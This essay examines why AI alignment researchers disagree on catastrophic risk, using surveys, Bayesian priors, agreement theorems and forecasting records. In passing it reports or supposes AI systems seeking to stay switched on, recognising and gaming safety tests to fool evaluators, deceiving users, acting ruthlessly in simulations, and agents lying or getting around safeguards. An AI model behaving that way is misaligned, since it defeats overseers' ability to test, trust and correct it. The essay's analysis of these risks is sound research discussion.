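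The last row of the table is the closest to a question about alignment, and it shows the smallest difference between the groups. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AIs to develop dangerous drives. The groups differed much more on whether people could turn such an AI off and how soon it might arrive.

Respondents also said how well they knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

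Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. It could equally be that people who aren't worried see no reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers alone may also account for much of the correlation, because they know the terms from their work and many chose that work because they were worried. They scored about 1.8 points lower than everyone else on whether the risks are overstated. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, those two differences would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity had no effect on opinion within either group.

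The survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents' opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain why well-informed people disagree, but it may still explain why some AI researchers are unconcerned, since most of the institute's sceptics were professional forecasters who had agreed to study the arguments.

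### Disagreement among alignment researchers

We wouldn't learn much from any of these studies about why Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree over whether current alignment methods will be enough. Participants answered questions about catastrophe, and people can think a catastrophe unlikely without having any opinion about those methods.

The available samples can't easily fill this gap. At most about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. The institute's concerned participants gave final estimates from 2.4% to 55%, a 23-fold range, but the project focused on the difference between that group and the sceptics. Koçak and colleagues had more material. Their models classified 324 conclusions as being about alignment and control, 102 of them optimistic and 164 pessimistic, but the researchers did not compare these in pairs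 as they did for existential risk. They have published their code and prompts, which others could use to make that comparison.

A better study would ask alignment researchers how likely superintelligence is to be aligned if somebody builds it, and which experimental results would change their estimate. McCaslin and colleagues came close when they asked whether, by 2070, there will be no AGI that performs well on the best alignment tests and that experts believe is aligned. But the answer would be yes if every AGI were misaligned and also if nobody had built one, though a misaligned AGI that recognised the tests and fooled the experts would make the answer no.

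## Priors, and why shared evidence has not closed the gap

Researchers can understand each other's arguments, read the same test results and still disagree about alignment. Probability theory explains how this can happen without anyone reasoning badly.

### How one result can support two conclusions

A new result changes someone's estimate by an amount that depends on two things. One is their prior, the probability they started with. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest when it uses odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9:

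new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that alignment is easy, meaning that ordinary training and testing will be enough even for superintelligence. She then sees that current models mostly behave well. If she thinks they would behave nearly as well at this stage even if alignment were hard, her likelihood ratio might be 1.2, which raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 1.2 to 9, or about 12%. If she thinks hard alignment would already have produced much worse behaviour, her ratio might be 10, and the same observation raises the odds to 10 to 9, or about 53%.

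Her ratio depends on when she thinks trouble would start. If alignment is hard, trouble might appear early, in models like today's, or late, only in models that people can no longer check. Suppose that models are certain to behave badly now if trouble comes early, and certain to behave well now otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that trouble comes late if alignment is hard. A probability of 83% gives a ratio of 1.2, and 10% gives a ratio of 10.

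She would stay at 12% or 53% however many more well-behaved models she saw, until somebody built a model that people couldn't check. Good behaviour rules out the early cases, but it is just as likely in the late cases as it is if alignment is easy.

Shared evidence can also move people's estimates further apart. Suppose two researchers both think it is 50% likely that a model is aligned, and it then gets a perfect score on a safety test. One thinks an aligned model is three times as likely as a misaligned one to get a perfect score, so her estimate rises to 75%. The other thinks a misaligned model would recognise the test and be twice as likely as an aligned one to get a perfect score, so his estimate falls to 33%.

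### Where priors come from

There are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a success rate, so people start from a comparison with something else. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, sceptics tended to start from the slow pace of most change, while those who were concerned tended to start from what happened to other animals after humans arrived. Superintelligence would be both a new technology and a more intelligent competitor, and no historical record can show which comparison fits better.

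Comparisons with engineering and with security also give very different priors. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from early 2026, expects AI safety to resemble nuclear or air safety, where people add precautions and patch faults until a system is safe enough. But if a misaligned AI is more like an intruder, it will look for whatever fault remains. Suppose a system has 1,000 weak points and engineers have fixed 999. An accident that strikes one at random has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the last one, while an intruder who can try them all will find it.

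The essay accepts that people would lose to a much smarter opponent. It concludes that developers have to prevent such an opponent from ever existing, and describes this as harder than ordinary safety work but not completely different from it.

Even a single project can support two priors. Apollo astronauts landed on the moon in six of seven attempts, or 86%. Those flights followed decades of frequent rocket crashes, so the figure is a good guide only for someone who expects AI developers to survive their early failures. Someone who expects the first serious failure to be fatal should use the record of early rockets instead.

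Some priors have little to do with AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that people's estimates of different risks in the 2022 tournament were correlated. He suggested that some people may think the world is more fragile than others do. Evidence about language models would do little to change that belief.

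People also differ in how far they trust long theoretical arguments. Suppose a sceptic gives disaster a 1% chance and then reads a persuasive argument that it is likely. If she thinks equally persuasive arguments exist for false conclusions half as often as for true ones, her estimate rises to 2%. If she thinks they exist only one-fiftieth as often, it rises to 34%. The institute's sceptics barely changed their estimates after weeks of discussion, as we would expect if they thought persuasive arguments for false conclusions were easy to produce.

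People who distrust theory can still worry about AI. In *Dialogue*, a written debate from January 2026, Gabriel Alfour argues that hardly anyone can reason correctly for more than a few steps without checking against reality. He trusts predictions only about worlds that differ from the present one in a couple of ways. He worries about AI because today's models regularly deceive him, and he thinks that assuming they will stop takes the kind of abstract reasoning he distrusts.

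### Olah's scale as a prior

Olah's graph shows these priors across five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. A person can state a prior by dividing 100% among the five. Hubinger says his own view is close to the one labelled "Anthropic" on the graph. He gives substantial weight to the harder levels, though he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

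*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes disagreement over alignment's true difficulty as a major reason p(doom) estimates vary, and compares levels of difficulty by the work each took. Its figures are rough estimates, mostly from AI models.

| Project | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
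| P versus NP (still unsolved in the essay) | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years so far |
| AI safety and alignment | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years so far |

P versus NP is further along the scale than Apollo, although people have spent far less time on it. It needs new ideas that few people can look for, so a government couldn't solve it by hiring 400,000 engineers.

The essay's central estimate is that alignment has received about 10,000 person-years of work, and it compares alignment with the other projects after the same amount. Steam engine safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was close to done. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when American engineers were still working from captured German V-2s. By the essay's estimate, alignment is somewhere between these two levels and 10–20% finished.

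This method can't replace a prior, because it requires a judgement about how much of the work so far will apply to superintelligence. Someone who thinks almost none of it will apply should disregard most of the 10,000 person-years, and would put alignment much nearer to P versus NP.

Two hypothetical researchers, Ines and Jonas, illustrate how shared evidence affects different priors on this scale. They agree that current models had an 80% chance of behaving as well as they do if alignment is no harder than building the steam engine was, and a 40% chance if it is harder.

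| Difficulty of alignment | Ines, before | Ines, after | Jonas, before | Jonas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine or easier | 20% | 33% | 70% | 82% |
| Apollo | 50% | 42% | 25% | 15% |
| P versus NP or harder | 30% | 25% | 5% | 3% |

Both become more hopeful by about the same amount, so the gap in the top row shrinks only from 50 to 49 points. If Ines thought good behaviour was equally likely at every level, she would stay at 20% and the gap would grow to 62 points.

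### Two colleagues and the same models

Leike and Hubinger both work on alignment at Anthropic, and Leike gave Hubinger feedback on the document that became *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. So their outlooks can't differ just because one of them doesn't know the other's arguments.

Early in 2025, Leike wrote an internal memo about his fear that much more reinforcement learning would make models deceptive. After the audit results improved, he admitted in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo "didn't age well".

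Hubinger agrees that today's models behave well. He would find it hard to choose between trusting what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what an average person would want after the same reflection. But he is asking whether people can align a system they can't check, and he would expect today's models to behave well whether or not they can. Leike also calls that problem unsolved. The two may agree about most of the evidence and differ mainly in how much they expect from the automated researchers that are supposed to arrive before such systems.

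Leike's main lesson from 2025 was that simple training methods are very effective at making models behave better. He added in a footnote that making an evil version of Claude would also be pretty easy. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that developers can shape a model's character than that models become good without that effort.

Hubinger's estimates for his three sources of risk show how someone can take evidence seriously yet hardly change their overall view. In early 2023, he and his co-authors argued that a model trained only to predict text would remain a predictor rather than become an agent with its own goals. Much larger models have since behaved this way, and he cut his estimate of catastrophe from pre-training from 5–10% to 1–5%. That implies he thought the evidence was roughly two to five times as likely if pre-training is safe as if it is not.

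He gave no new figures for the risks from malicious characters and from training on long tasks. If those two risks are unchanged and all three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 32–43% to 29–39%. Two years of evidence lowered the total by only about three points because it reduced the risk he had always considered the smallest.

Developers have hardly encountered the risk from long tasks yet, so Hubinger wants researchers to create it deliberately in models they can still check. The results could have a large likelihood ratio because the experiment would test the claim that he and the optimists dispute.

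Garriga-Alonso draws a much stronger conclusion from current models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he says the classic story was that training would make AIs value things humans don't. He has become fairly convinced that this story is wrong, because the AIs he observes are "really nice and somewhat naive". He is right if the story was about models like these, but Hubinger's version concerns training that had barely begun.

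*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between these two. It finds that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Someone with this view could accept every favourable result and still grow more worried. If the number of failures halves each year but the damage from each failure quadruples, the expected damage doubles each year.

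### Why Dalrymple changed his mind

Dalrymple changed his mind much more. Transformer reported that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Moving from the midpoint of the first range to that of the second requires evidence about 12 times as likely if AI doesn't cause extinction as if it does.

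He explained his reasons later that year in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution. At eight, he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and came to believe that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. He gave up this belief because of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games and beat an earlier version that had studied many. He thought that if a machine could become that good without learning from people, it could also become dangerous without acquiring their values.

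He then tested each new language model for signs of wisdom and saw none until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 impressed him. In *Dialogue*, he says the recent behaviour of models is "vastly more likely" under his childhood view than under the one that replaced it. He now thinks the most efficient way for an AI to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent.

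Dalrymple's other main evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. For example, models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training them in one virtue should strengthen the others. Alfour says he cares very little about these experiments, partly because he has trained many models himself and the result may look trivial to him.

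By the time of the interview, Dalrymple's p(doom) was below 5%. He divided it into five scenarios of about one percentage point each, including an engineered pandemic and a war between two groups of AIs. He gave only one point to the possibility that AIs do not converge on wisdom after all. That estimate is very confident, given that he had already reversed his view on this question twice.

Dalrymple admits that other people can't inspect his best evidence, which comes from long conversations with models. He said listeners would be wrong to change their estimates because of how convinced he is. Alfour goes further and argues that people's minds adapt to whatever they spend time with. He had expected the conversations to change Dalrymple's mind. If a model that only seemed wise would have persuaded Dalrymple just as easily, his conversion gives others almost no evidence about whether the models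 are wise.

Dalrymple's interviewer raised the awkward result that Claude had behaved ruthlessly in simulated businesses, while OpenAI's models had been fair. Dalrymple suspects that Anthropic's inoculation prompting accidentally taught Claude to treat tests as games. He says he can't prove this, but he may be right. Alfour complains more generally that people can nearly always patch an old theory this way, so weak evidence seldom makes them abandon it.

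Dalrymple also said that in 2022 he and the researcher Andrew Critch both put p(doom) between 70% and 80%. They have since discussed the evidence, and Critch has become less worried partly as a result, but Dalrymple would say only that Critch's figure was below 50%. Starting from similar estimates and talking at length did not ensure that they changed their minds by similar amounts.

### What agreement theorems require

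In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people have the same prior and their estimates of the probability of an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

For example, suppose two engineers both start with a 50% chance that a model is safe. Each runs a separate test that a safe model passes 75% of the time and an unsafe one 25% of the time. If the model passes one test and fails the other, one engineer's estimate rises to 75% and the other's falls to 25%. When they compare estimates, each can work out the other's result, and both return to 50%. If the model passes both tests, both engineers estimate 75%, then move to 90% after comparing, because each has learned the result of a second test.

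Now suppose they had started at 90% and 10%. After the model passes both tests, one is at 99% and the other at 50%. They can tell each other everything they know and still keep those estimates, because the theorem doesn't apply to people whose priors differ.

People who acquired a prior by accident have good reason to hold it less firmly. Dalrymple, for example, might have started out with a different one if he had read another book at the age of eight. But knowing this doesn't settle which prior they should adopt instead. Each side can also attribute the other's prior to accident, suspecting that optimists have spent too long around useful products or that pessimists have spent too long around stories of disaster.

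The theorem's other conditions fail here too. A p(doom) on its own doesn't show the evidence behind it, or even which outcome the person means. The theorem also assumes perfect reasoners who can think through everything that follows from what they know, which real people can't do. Dalrymple makes a similar criticism of standard Bayesian reasoning, which assumes that people can list every possible explanation in advance. Some people also avoid the evidence. Gowers admits that he put off thinking about extinction because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities he didn't want.

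A second result seems more promising because it allows different priors. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who keep receiving the same evidence will almost certainly end up making nearly the same predictions, provided neither has completely ruled out anything the other considers possible. Someone 100% certain of doom or of safety could break this condition, but few people claim to be.

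However, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. Suppose a pessimist gives easy alignment a 10% chance. Two independent results that each favor easy alignment by a likelihood ratio of 10 would take her above 90%. If the ratio is only 1.2, she needs 25 independent results. Twenty-five audits of closely related models by the same method would count for much less.

The theorem also concerns predictions about what people will observe. If the view that alignment is easy and the view that trouble comes late predict the same behaviour from every model people can check, two researchers could agree completely about the next ten models and still disagree about superintelligence, possibly until a catastrophe settled the question.

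### Whether track records can settle it

Another approach is to trust whoever has predicted AI best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises a 2025 review of the institute's 2022 tournament. By the time of the review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

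| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

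Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the fair figure is much closer to the ratio for a single question.

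Climate experts, however, overestimated progress more than the superforecasters did, both for green hydrogen and for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The AI experts may have been more accurate because they understood their field better, or because specialists generally expect their own technologies to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

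The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about the risk, that would have been some reason to side with them. The resolved questions covered capabilities, weapons and energy but not alignment, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of good judgement about alignment. More questions will resolve in 2030.

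Alignment researchers also have track records. Hubinger was right about pre-training, and Leike's memo was too pessimistic. But these are single predictions that the two men chose to mention, and neither was about superintelligence. Dalrymple predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will be gone by 2032. Alfour would count real progress on such dilemmas as evidence that there is a single natural concept of good for AIs to learn, though even then an AI might understand goodness without caring about it.

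### Whether a consensus could still form

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, argues that people will never agree on subtle questions about priors, but that science can still identify evidence with very large likelihood ratios. She compares science to a court, which ignores even informative rumours because it needs rules that people with different biases can accept. Enough solid evidence can then outweigh almost anyone's prior.

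This process is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons a scientific consensus took about another 80 years. AI changes too fast for that. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slower. When it tried to test tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

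Cotra still thinks there is a chance that a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards will form in time. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and all of this has now happened. The public has also seen thousands of examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She expects rapid progress to keep producing evidence, so agreement could come faster than it did on climate change or tobacco.

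Her hope is more realistic for bad news than for good news. Suppose every attempt to fix a severe fault failed, and Ines and Jonas agreed that this was 20 times as likely if alignment is harder than the steam engine than if it is not. Ines's estimate of the chance that it is no harder would fall from 33% to about 2%, and Jonas's from 82% to 19%, so both would probably want strict standards. Good behaviour from models that people can check can't be 20 times as likely if alignment is no harder, for anyone who thinks more than one in 20 of the hard cases would show no trouble until later.
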